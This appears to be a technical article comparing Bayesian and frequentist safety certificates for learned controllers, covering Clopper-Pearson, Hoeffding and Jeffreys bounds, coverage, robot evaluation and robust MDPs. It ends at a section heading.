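# Bayesian and Frequentist Safety Certificates: Why One Is Less Conservative and What It Assumes

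## What a safety certificate claims and what "95 percent" can mean

A safety certificate is a statement, computed from data at a chosen confidence level, that a learned controller's violation rate, cost or loss is below some limit. Engineers use certificates because a finite test never reveals a system's true failure rate and they often cannot look inside the system. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes telecom operators who must accept or reject control software that vendors deliver as a sealed program or a remote service. The operator can only run the software, record what happens and infer a limit from the record.

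A frequentist certificate has to be reliable whatever the true system is. A Bayesian certificate starts from a prior belief about which systems are likely, and has to be reliable only on average across those systems, weighted by that belief. The Bayesian bound is often much tighter for the same data. Both certificates can be labelled "95 percent", but the two labels have "radically different meanings" (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*).

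### Policies, constraints and violation rates

Most controllers in this field are policies, or rules that select an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns the policy by trial and error or from recorded data. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot and for a small drone that had to fly between waypoints without hitting anything.

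The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). For the drone, the states are its possible positions and speeds, and the actions are the commands to its rotors. Transition probabilities, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. Each step also earns a reward, such as one for progress towards the next waypoint. The policy's return is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. An episode is one run from start to finish, here one flight.

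Engineers seldom know the transition probabilities of a real machine, since draughts, battery charge and small differences between motors all affect them. They have to learn about the machine from data, which requires statistics.

A safety constraint can take more than one form. A constrained MDP attaches a cost to each step and requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget. A probabilistic constraint requires the whole flight to stay inside a safe region with at least a stated probability. Suppose the cost counts the time steps that the drone spends touching an obstacle. One policy crashes in 1 flight out of 100 and then lies against the wall for 50 steps. Another brushes the wall for a single step in 50 flights out of 100. Both average half a step of contact per flight, but the second policy collides in 50 times as many flights. The two forms are therefore not equivalent, although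 a suitably chosen cost can force the collision probability down, as Mestres and colleagues show.

The violation rate is the unknown true probability that one trial, mile or episode breaks the constraint. The unit and the definition of a violation are both part of the claim. Zhao and colleagues bound fatalities and crashes of self-driving cars per mile, while a drone operator would more naturally count flights. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its safety cost exceeds the budget or if the policy does not complete the task. Without the second condition, a policy could look safe by ending every episode at once.

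### From data to a pass or a fail

In practice, a certificate is the output of a rule that computes a bound from data and then compares the bound with a limit. In CORE-RL, the evaluator runs $N$ independent episodes, counts the failures, and uses the count to compute an upper bound on the failure probability. The policy passes only if this bound is no higher than the largest failure probability the operator will accept.

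This rule contains two percentages that are easy to confuse. A drone operator might demand a collision rate of at most 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The 5 percent is the risk the operator tolerates, and the 95 percent concerns the error from observing only a limited number of flights. Raising the confidence to 99 percent raises the bound on the collision rate, while lowering the limit to 1 percent makes the test harder to pass without changing the bound.

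The rule also has to account for how the policy was chosen. If an engineer tries many policies and keeps the one with the best safety record, that record partly reflects luck. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore certifies a policy from its model-free algorithm on a separate batch of data that was not used to choose it. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) tests several candidate policies each time the planner replans, and holds each test to a stricter error level so that the total error stays within its limit.

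A failed test may mean only that there is too little data, not that the policy is dangerous. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) builds this outcome into its algorithms, which may return "No Solution Found" when the data cannot support the constraint. An algorithm that always returned this result would satisfy every safety requirement but be useless. A loose bound therefore matters even to someone who cares only about safety, because good policies will fail the test or need more test flights to pass it.

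### Two guarantees at 95 percent

Let $\theta$ be the drone's true violation rate, $D$ the data from its test flights, and $U(D)$ the upper bound that the rule computes from them. Let $\delta$ be the permitted error probability, 0.05 for a 95 percent certificate. A frequentist bound satisfies

$$\Pr_{D}\big[\theta \le U(D) \mid \theta\big] \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

and a credible bound, its Bayesian counterpart, satisfies

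$$\Pr_{\theta}\big[\theta \le U(D) \mid D\big] \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for the data } D \text{ at hand}.$$

Both guarantees have the same inequality inside the brackets, but they differ in what is random. The frequentist guarantee treats the system as fixed and the data as random. The drone has one collision rate, and repeating the test flights would have produced a different record and a different bound. The Bayesian guarantee treats the data as fixed and the system as random, so probability describes which collision rates remain plausible given the record. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) sets out this contrast for MDPs and applies it to returns, where a safe estimate is a number that lies at or below the policy's true return with probability at least $1-\delta$.

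A procedure's coverage is the share of repeated datasets in which the bound it produces is correct, with the true system held fixed. Coverage describes the procedure, not any single bound, and it can vary with the true system. The frequentist guarantee requires coverage of at least 95 percent for every system that the assumptions allow. CORE-RL, for example, assumes that the episodes are independent and share one failure probability, so the evaluator resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode.

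A credible bound needs assumptions of this kind and one ingredient more. The prior $\pi(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over the unknown rate before the data come in. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ gives the probability of the observed data under each candidate rate. For $k$ collisions in $n$ independent flights it is proportional to $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it sums to one:

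$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,\pi(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over the rate given the data. A 95 percent credible bound is a value that the rate falls below with at least 95 percent posterior probability.

Roboticists use both approaches. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) seeks a confidence interval for a policy's average performance, with probability defined over the draw of the test sample. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) starts from a uniform prior over a robot's success rate and plots the posterior after its trials. In control engineering, *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) constructs a filter that keeps a physical system inside a safe region when its energy function is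 learned from data. The guarantee is a posterior probability, calculated by subtracting two error allowances from one, the first for the learned energy function and the second for the predicted motion.

An algorithm can use a Bayesian model and still give a frequentist guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that model an unknown safety function with a Bayesian method but guarantee safety in the frequentist sense, where the function is fixed and chance enters only through the data, for example as measurement noise. The spread of the posterior does not automatically give a bound that holds in this sense.

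People often read a frequentist certificate as though it were a Bayesian one. "95 percent confidence" sounds like a 95 percent chance that this particular drone is safe, but the frequentist guarantee contains no such number. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, show how far apart the two readings can be. Their procedure certifies that a selection of recorded episodes, meant for training a policy, contains at most a stated fraction of unsafe ones, and it refuses when it cannot. The guarantee limits the probability that the procedure certifies and is wrong. The probability that it is wrong, given that it has certified, can be as large as

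$$\frac{\delta}{\Pr[\text{certify}]},$$

which is no limit at all where certificates are rare. On one simulated walking task the procedure certified in under 1 percent of calibration draws, and every one of those certificates was false. The guarantee still held, since false certificates stayed well below the permitted 10 percent of all draws.

### Why a credible bound is right on average

A credible bound comes with no promise about coverage for any particular drone. It does have the right coverage on average, if the average runs over systems drawn from its own prior. Write $C(\theta)$ for the coverage at true rate $\theta$. Then

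$$\int C(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta = \Pr\big[\theta \le U(D)\big]$$
$$= \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\Pr\big[\theta \le U(D) \mid D\big]\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The first line averages the coverage over systems, which gives the overall probability that the bound is correct when both system and data are random. The second line computes the same probability by averaging over datasets instead. Each term in that average is at least $1-\delta$ by the definition of a credible bound, so the average is too. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues, 2004) proves the result for particle counts by exchanging a sum and an integral in the same way.

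Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, explain the average by imagining a laboratory that studies one phenomenon after another, each with its own true value. They call the share of the laboratory's intervals that contain the true value labwise coverage. A credible interval attains the stated level when the prior matches the population of phenomena the laboratory studies. A frequentist interval attains it for any population, because its coverage is at least the stated level at every possible true value.

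To illustrate the difference, suppose a workshop builds drones. 95 percent of them are sound and collide in 1 percent of flights, while 5 percent have a hidden flaw and collide in 30 percent. An inspector who knows these shares uses them as the prior and gives each drone three test flights. After three clean flights, the posterior probability of a flaw is about 2 percent, so the 95 percent credible bound is a collision rate of 1 percent. If the drone collides in any test flight, the probability of a flaw rises above 5 percent, and the bound rises to 30 percent.

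This bound is always correct for sound drones. But a flawed drone completes three clean flights about 34 percent of the time, and the bound is then wrong, so its coverage for flawed drones is only 66 percent. Coverage across all the workshop's drones is 98 percent, which is above the stated level because the bound can take only two values. Fewer than one in fifty of the drones with three clean flights are flawed. The last two figures no longer hold if a new supplier raises the share of flawed drones and the inspector keeps the old prior.

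A frequentist inspector cannot report a bound of 1 percent after three clean flights. A flawed drone would produce that record far more than 5 percent of the time, and the bound has to be right for flawed drones too, however rare they are. The bound must stay at 30 percent until there are more flights. This is one reason Bayesian certificates are tighter. A credible bound can often be wrong on systems the prior treats as rare if it is seldom wrong on common ones, whereas a frequentist bound has to meet its level even in the worst case. In a simulation where the prior matched the population exactly, Gustafson and Greenland found that Bayesian and frequentist intervals had equal labwise coverage, but the Bayesian ones were considerably shorter.

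How far coverage falls short for particular systems depends on the problem and the prior. In extreme cases, it can fall to zero. Heinrich and colleagues consider a count of rare events over a known background, with a prior proportional to one over the event rate. That prior is so steep near zero that all the posterior probability lies at a rate of zero, whatever the count, so the upper limit is wrong for every positive rate. With a flat prior, coverage in their examples never fell below the stated level.

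*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) shows a practical way to check whether credible intervals miss more often at some true values than at others. The paper simulated 1,000 datasets, each from a different true value, and about 5 percent of the 95 percent credible intervals missed. It then took 20 of the true values that had led to a miss and generated 1,000 new datasets from each. The intervals missed in 3.7 to 5.4 percent of the new datasets at each value, so the earlier misses were due to chance in the data, not a weakness at those values. This check covered only 20 values, while a frequentist guarantee must hold at every value.

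### Two senses of conservatism

Averaging explains only part of the gap. Many frequentist bounds rest on concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average can stray from its mean under weak assumptions. These bounds can be looser than even worst-case coverage requires. Statisticians call such bounds conservative, but the word has a second sense, and a bound can be conservative in only one of the two.

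In the first sense, a bound is conservative if its coverage exceeds the stated level. For example, a 95 percent bound that is correct in 99.9 percent of repeated datasets is wrong in only 0.1 percent of them, although it was allowed to be wrong in 5 percent. Frequentists treat coverage below the stated level as a serious defect and coverage above it as tolerable. Heinrich and colleagues explain that some excess is unavoidable with counts. The number of collisions is always a whole number, so coverage jumps up and down as the true rate changes, and a procedure whose coverage never falls below 95 percent must exceed 95 percent at some rates.

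In the other sense, a bound is conservative if it lies further from the truth than the data and the confidence level require. Coverage does not measure this distance. For example, suppose a rule ignores the test flights and reports an upper bound on the collision rate of 100 percent with probability 0.95 and zero otherwise. The rule is worthless, but its coverage is exactly 95 percent for any drone with a collision rate strictly between zero and 100 percent.

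Petrik and Russell used simulations to measure how often a 95 percent estimate of a policy's return was too high and how far it lay from the true optimal return. In a one-step test problem, estimates from a concentration inequality and from a Bayesian credible region were never too high, so both had coverage above 95 percent, but the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true optimal return. Plugging in the average transition probabilities gave the closest estimates, but these were too high so often that they gave no meaningful protection.

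After three flights, there is too little data to estimate a collision rate precisely, so even a good method will give an upper bound well above the true rate. To tell whether a bound is looser than necessary, one has to compare it with other bounds computed from the same data at the same confidence level, and check the coverage of each.

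## Bounding a violation rate from repeated trials

The simplest setting for comparing Bayesian and frequentist certificates is a count of violations in repeated trials. A tester flies the drone $n$ times, counts $k$ collisions, and assumes that each flight independently has the same unknown probability $\theta$ of ending in a collision. The count then follows a binomial distribution, so the tester can calculate the probability of any count for any candidate value of $\theta$.

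### Four upper bounds

The loosest of the four comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to averages of independent values between 0 and 1, and it limits the probability that such an average falls short of its mean by $\varepsilon$ or more to $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$U_{\text{H}} = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

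The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the binomial distribution itself. For each candidate rate, the tester asks how probable a record with $k$ or fewer collisions would be. The higher the rate, the less probable such a record becomes, and the bound is the rate at which its probability has fallen to $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\theta^i(1-\theta)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

The true rate can exceed this bound only if the flights produced an unusually low count, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ whatever the true rate is. Statisticians therefore call the method exact, although its coverage can exceed 95 percent because counts are whole numbers.

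The solution is a quantile of a Beta distribution. $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ is a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Writing $Q_{1-\delta}$ for the value below which a share $1-\delta$ of the distribution lies,

$$U_{\text{CP}} = Q_{1-\delta}\big[\text{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k)\big].$$

GS and colleagues chose Clopper-Pearson for CORE-RL because its guarantee holds at every sample size and failure probability, and evaluators of sealed software often cannot run very many episodes.

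A Bayesian tester also needs a prior. A $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ prior is convenient, since $k$ collisions in $n$ flights turn it into the posterior $\text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k)$. The uniform prior has $a=b=1$ and treats all rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior has $a=b=\tfrac12$. Statisticians often use it as a default because it leads to the same conclusions whether they express the unknown as a probability or as odds. It concentrates near 0 and 1, and gives rates below 1 percent a prior probability of 6.4 percent, compared with 1 percent under the uniform prior. The two credible bounds are

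$$U_{\text{unif}} = Q_{1-\delta}\big[\text{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1)\big],$$
$$U_{\text{Jeff}} = Q_{1-\delta}\big[\text{Beta}(k+\tfrac12,\; n-k+\tfrac12)\big].$$

### One hundred trials without a violation

Suppose the drone completes 100 flights without a collision. Hoeffding's formula gives a bound of $\sqrt{\ln 20/200}$, or 12.2 percent. The Clopper-Pearson equation reduces to $(1-\theta)^{100} = 0.05$, so the bound is $1-0.05^{1/100}$, or 2.95 percent. With a uniform prior, the bound is $1-0.05^{1/101}$, or 2.92 percent. The Jeffreys bound, computed numerically, is 1.90 percent.

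The table also compares the methods' bounds after three violations, each method's coverage when the true rate is just above its bound for a clean record, and the number of clean trials each needs to certify a limit of 1 percent.

| 95% upper bound | 0 violations in 100 | 3 violations in 100 | Coverage just above the clean-record bound | Clean trials for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 12.2% | 15.2% | over 99.99% | 14,979 |
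| Clopper-Pearson | 2.95% | 7.6% | 95.0% | 299 |
| Uniform prior | 2.92% | 7.5% | 94.8% | 298 |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.90% | 6.9% | 85.3% | 191 |

The bound in the third row is less than a quarter of the bound in the first, but almost all of that reduction comes from using an exact calculation rather than from Bayesian inference. The Hoeffding and Jeffreys bounds differ by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the loose Hoeffding inequality with the exact frequentist calculation removes 9.3 of those points, moving from there to a uniform prior removes another 0.03, and moving from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior removes one more.

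The exact and uniform-prior bounds are close because their formulas differ only in the second Beta parameter, which is larger by one with the uniform prior. The uniform-prior bound is therefore the Clopper-Pearson bound for a record with one more clean trial. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is also a posterior quantile, for a prior proportional to $1/(1-\theta)$. This prior puts so much weight on high violation rates that it does not integrate to one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe the Clopper-Pearson interval as a credible interval "with the uniform prior removed".

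Hoeffding's bound is loose here because it uses only the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1. It has to allow for outcomes as variable as fair coin tosses, while the results for a drone that rarely crashes vary far less. Its margin also shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, whereas the exact bound for a clean record shrinks in proportion to the number itself. Hoeffding's bound therefore requires 50 times as many clean trials as the exact bound to certify a limit of 1 percent.

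*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) avoids this weakness by using a version of the Chernoff bound that accounts for how close the observed rate is to 0 or 1. For no failures in 100 trials it gives 2.95 percent, the same as Clopper-Pearson, and for three failures it gives 9.1 percent. The paper applies the bound to language models that should almost never give a ridiculous answer. If the limit is 0.052 percent, 1,000 answers without a ridiculous one are too few to show that a model meets it, but 10,000 are enough. If a person must assess each answer for 10 dollars, the larger test costs 100,000 dollars. The same arithmetic leads to enormous mileage requirements for self-driving cars.

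Hoeffding's inequality remains useful when each outcome is a score rather than a yes or no, such as the share of a task that a robot completes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* lists it among the standard methods for such scores, along with Bernstein's inequality and newer intervals based on betting strategies. The paper then considers whether many simulated runs can supplement a few real ones without invalidating the interval.

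### The price of the Jeffreys prior

For a 1 percent limit, the Jeffreys bound requires 108 fewer clean flights than the 299 that Clopper-Pearson requires, but its coverage falls well below 95 percent at some violation rates. If the drone's true rate is just above 1.90 percent, a clean record of 100 flights gives a bound that is too low. This happens with probability $(1-0.019)^{100}$, or about 15 percent, so coverage is only 85 percent.

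If the true rate is below 1.90 percent, the bound is never wrong, because even a record with no collisions gives a bound of 1.90 percent. Coverage drops just above that rate, then recovers as collision-free records become rarer, reaching 95 percent again at a true rate of 2.95 percent. It falls again, to about 90 percent, when the true rate is just above 3.8 percent, the bound after one collision. If an operator's limit is 1.9 percent and the drone's true rate is 2 percent, the drone will pass the test about 13 percent of the time, even though the certificate is labeled 95 percent.

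The Jeffreys prior is a mathematical default, not an estimate from drone records. It assigns the same probability to a collision rate above 99 percent as to one below 1 percent, so it is hard for a tester to defend the tighter bound by arguing that the prior describes the drones that come up for testing. A prior based on real experience could justify an even tighter bound, but it could also be wrong.

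With the uniform prior, coverage falls short of 95 percent by much less, only a fraction of a percentage point at low violation rates. Choosing between the two priors therefore matters far more here than choosing between an exact frequentist bound and a uniform-prior one. With three collisions in 100 flights, the gap between the priors already narrows to 0.6 points because the data are more informative about the rate.

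### Sample savings in statistical model checking

Engineers have measured these differences most carefully in statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a system has some property by running random simulations of it. One version estimates every transition probability of a Markov decision process, then uses the estimates to calculate the probability of the property. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) used the standard approach as its baseline, dividing the permitted error equally among the transitions and applying Hoeffding's inequality to each. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper-Pearson, and changing nothing else, reduced the required number of samples by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44, averaging 1.28.

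That is a modest saving beside the factor of 50 in the table, and the difference lies in the question. Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated how many samples guarantee a given precision whatever the data turn out to be. The hardest case is an observed share of one half, where outcomes are as variable as Hoeffding's inequality assumes. For narrow two-sided intervals the ratio of the two sample sizes then approaches

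$$\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{z^2},$$

where $z$ is the $1-\delta/2$ quantile of the standard normal distribution. The ratio is 1.92 for $\delta = 0.05$ but only 1.31 for $\delta = 0.0001$. A model with many transitions leaves each one a very small share of the permitted error, and so gains less from the exact method.

An estimate of a single probability can use the whole error allowance. According to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), a 95 percent confidence interval with a half-width of 0.01 requires 18,445 simulation runs with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson.

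Meggendorfer and colleagues also report much larger savings on complete problems, by factors of 2 to 134. In the most extreme case, a model of a network protocol, 455 samples gave at least the precision that the baseline reached with 61,140. These savings come from both the better interval and shortcuts that exploit the model's structure, such as ignoring transitions that cannot affect the property, so they do not measure the effect of the interval alone.

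None of these savings involves a prior. Meggendorfer and colleagues considered the Jeffreys interval but rejected it. They assume that the tester knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are, and they see no way to justify a prior for systems in general from that knowledge alone. They accept Bayesian methods as an option where the prior is known.

Both papers require coverage of at least the stated level for every possible value of the unknown probability, and reject methods that achieve it only on average. Neither credible bound meets this standard in the 100-trial example. At violation rates below 5 percent, the Jeffreys bound falls short of 95 percent coverage by almost ten percentage points at worst, and the uniform-prior bound by less than a quarter of a point. When the true rate is very close to 100 percent, both bounds always fall below it, because even 100 violations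 in 100 trials give an upper bound slightly below 100 percent.

Many frequentist tools also use unsound methods by default. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing model checkers. Of eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, three of them the Hoeffding bound. Another ten tools set the number of runs to reach a precision the user specifies, and only two of these used a sound method.

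The usual mistake is to recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This invalidates even the Clopper-Pearson guarantee, because the interval's width depends on the same data as the estimate, and a lucky series of runs without violations can narrow the interval and end the test early. The safe alternative is to calculate the number of runs in advance from the worst case. A tester can also allocate part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate and use it to set the size of the main test.

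In 2024 Meggendorfer and two colleagues listed the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, a normal approximation with an added safety margin, as a sound method. A later paper that all three worked on with Budde reclassifies it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels and at probabilities close to 0 or 1, which are the conditions safety certificates usually involve.

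### Coverage at small sample sizes

At small sample sizes, the textbook interval based on the normal distribution does worse than any of the four bounds. This Wald interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate $\hat\theta = k/n$:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}.$$

If no violations occur in the trials, the standard error is zero and the normal interval shrinks to a single point at a violation rate of zero. Budde and colleagues demonstrate the danger with an average reward dominated by a rare event, which has a probability of one in a thousand. Each test consisted of 500 runs, and the nominal 95 percent normal interval contained the true average in only about 39 percent of tests, because the event never occurred in most of them.

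Bowyer and colleagues measured this problem for language model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution, generated 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and repeated the experiment five times. With 100 observations, the 95 percent normal interval covered the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and coverage was worse at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also covered it too rarely. Uniform-prior credible intervals and Wilson intervals had coverage close to the stated level, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

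This design favours the uniform-prior interval because the simulation drew its true rates from the same prior, so the result provides little evidence about the worst case. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true rates while keeping the uniform prior for inference. Compared with the normal intervals, which are a low standard, the credible intervals generally had at least as good coverage.

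Studies that hold the true rate fixed are more informative for safety. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated nominal 95 percent intervals over a range of sample sizes and true proportions. Clopper-Pearson coverage was almost always above 95 percent, but the intervals were modestly wider. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the target but fell to 89 percent with 11 trials and a true proportion of 0.95. The paper's preferred method is the Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified relative of Wilson's, whose coverage never fell below 92.5 percent.

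For a safety test, it also matters which side an interval misses on, and a two-sided coverage figure does not separate dangerous misses from harmless ones. Suppose the proportion of 0.95 is a success rate, so the policy fails 5 percent of the time. The Wilson interval then misses when the policy fails two or more times in 11 trials, and it lies entirely above the true failure rate, so the tester errs on the side of caution. After a clean record, the upper bound can instead fall below the true rate. With no violations in 100 trials, the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.6 percent, and coverage just above that rate is about 93 percent.

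*A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) computed coverage separately for each combination of sample size and true proportion, whereas an influential earlier study averaged over proportions. The 2025 paper recommends the adjusted Wilson interval, especially for small samples and proportions near 0 or 1. The smallest proportion it considers is 1 percent, so it gives no figures for the rarer violations that many certificates concern.

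### Reporting a robot's success rate

Robotics researchers often have only ten to fifty rollouts (runs of the policy) per task. With so few, the choice of method matters more than with 100. After ten rollouts without a violation, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is 25.9 percent with Clopper-Pearson, 23.8 percent with a uniform prior and 17.1 percent with the Jeffreys prior.

Two-sided intervals are just as wide. The Wilson interval is 72 to 100 percent for ten successes in ten trials, and 0 to 28 percent for none. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, runs ten trials per task and warns that zero successes in ten do not imply a success probability of zero. However, it computes its bootstrap intervals by redrawing each task's outcomes from the observed success rate, so a task with no successes has none in any redraw and adds nothing to the reported uncertainty.

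Other groups plot the whole posterior. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tests each task 50 times on real robots and 200 times in simulation. It starts from a uniform prior and draws the resulting Beta distribution as a violin plot, whose width shows how plausible each success rate is. The paper prefers these plots to confidence intervals because they show more than two endpoints, and because readers often wrongly assume that two policies with overlapping intervals cannot differ significantly. The prior still affects the plots. One policy never succeeded at setting a breakfast table, yet its distribution has a mean above zero. With a uniform prior and no successes in 50 rollouts, the mean is 1.9 percent.

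The same paper switches to frequentist methods to test whether one policy is better than another. It compares success rates with a sequential test that limits the probability of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent, with a stricter limit for each pair when it compares several policies. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) instead runs a reference policy and a policy that communicates less on the same scenarios, then computes Clopper-Pearson bounds on how often only one of them succeeds. The policy that communicates less passes if these bounds, adjusted by a union bound for all the policies compared, show that its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference policy's.

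Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, show why papers should report counts as well as percentages. Two policies made a robot flip and serve a pancake. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83 percent) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65 percent). Starting from uniform priors, the paper estimates a probability of 0.11 that B is actually better. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, that probability falls to practically zero.

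Fisher's exact test, the standard frequentist counterpart, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.19 for the original counts. Part of the difference again comes from a prior. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham, which shows that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors that assume the worst about the policy that appears better and the best about the other. With these priors, the posterior probability that B is better is also 0.19. Such priors still have a noticeable effect when there are fewer than 20 attempts per policy.

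The exact (Clopper-Pearson) and uniform-prior methods give closer results when bounding one policy's failure rate. Policy A failed in 3 of 18 attempts. The 95 percent upper bound is 37.7 percent with Clopper-Pearson and 35.9 percent with a uniform prior. Both bounds are far above the observed rate of 17 percent, so neither would support a strict safety limit.

All these calculations assume that rollouts are independent and have the same probability of success, which is hard to arrange with a physical robot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so the 25 runs of each policy contain less information about new arrangements than 25 independent runs would. The probability of success can also change over time. After a reorganisation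 of the laboratory, one policy failed all eight of its runs from arrangements where it had previously succeeded 13 times out of 20. If its success rate were still 65 percent, the probability of eight failures in a row would be about 0.02 percent.

Errors in recording outcomes also limit how low a violation rate the trials can establish. In the work on large behavior models, a second group rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and disagreed with the original success label in 2.3 percent of cases. That disagreement rate is about as large as the violation rates that 100 trials without a violation are supposed to rule out, and none of the four bounds accounts for such errors.

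Bayesian methods can have an advantage when trials come in groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated test questions in clusters, giving each cluster its own success probability. Of the intervals they compared, only a Bayesian one that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. They knew of no readily available frequentist method for such data. The Bayesian interval did better largely because its likelihood matched the structure of the data, although the simulation again drew its true values from the method's own prior.

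## Bounding a policy's return when the dynamics or the reward is unknown

Testing a policy by counting collisions requires flying it. An engineer with records of earlier flights can instead estimate the drone's transition probabilities, build an MDP from them, and calculate a new policy's return before flying it. That calculation needs a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. There can be thousands of these, and errors in a few can make a bad policy look good, so the certificate is a lower bound on the policy's true return. If the bound is too low, the engineer can keep the old policy or collect more data.

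### Robust Markov decision processes

Petrik and Russell calculate such bounds with a robust MDP. For each state $s$ and action $a$, a robust MDP has an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, which contains all the transition probabilities that remain plausible given the data. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. In a robust MDP, the values satisfy

$$\hat v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \big(r_{s,a} + \gamma\, p^{\mathsf T}\hat v\big),$$

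where $r_{s,a}$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $p^{\mathsf T}\hat v$ is the average value of the next state if the transition probabilities are $p$. The policy takes the best action against the worst plausible probabilities. If every ambiguity set contains the true probabilities, the return calculated in this way cannot exceed the true return.

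The minimum applies separately to each state and action, so the bound may combine a headwind on the way to a waypoint with a headwind on the way back, even though no single day has both. Researchers call uncertainty sets with this structure rectangular. They accept the extra conservatism because rectangular robust MDPs are quick to solve. This conservatism affects Bayesian and frequentist bounds alike.

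### Hoeffding regions and credible regions

The standard frequentist ambiguity set is a region around the observed transition frequencies $\bar p_{s,a}$. Petrik and Russell measure distance with the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n_{s,a}$ recorded transitions from state $s$ under action $a$, the Hoeffding region contains every $p$ with

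$$\lVert p-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}}\,\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

The $2^S$ comes from a union bound over sets of next states. The $L_1$ distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any such set. There are $2^S$ sets, and Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for all of them at once. The factor $SA$ extends the guarantee to every state-action pair.

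This makes the region very large in all but the smallest problems. With 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, a radius of 0.2 requires about 3,900 samples of each state-action pair, or nearly 1.6 million in total. The number of samples needed per pair grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

Petrik and Russell also derive a smaller region for problems where the engineer knows how the states rank in value. Only groups of the best few states then matter, so there are about $S$ groups to consider instead of $2^S$. The same example then requires about 680 samples per pair. Their experiments use this region even where the ranking is unknown, to find out how much of the looseness comes from the $2^S$ term.

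The Bayesian counterpart starts from a prior over the transition probabilities, typically a Dirichlet, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It draws samples from the posterior, measures their $L_1$ distances from the posterior mean, and chooses the smallest radius that leaves out at most a share $\delta/(SA)$ of the samples. This credible region needs no concentration inequality, but it still requires a union bound over states and actions. In one experiment with 20 states, two actions and $\delta = 0.1$, that share is 0.25 percent. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 samples for each state-action pair, so the two or three most extreme samples determined the radius.

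### Protecting only the value functions that matter

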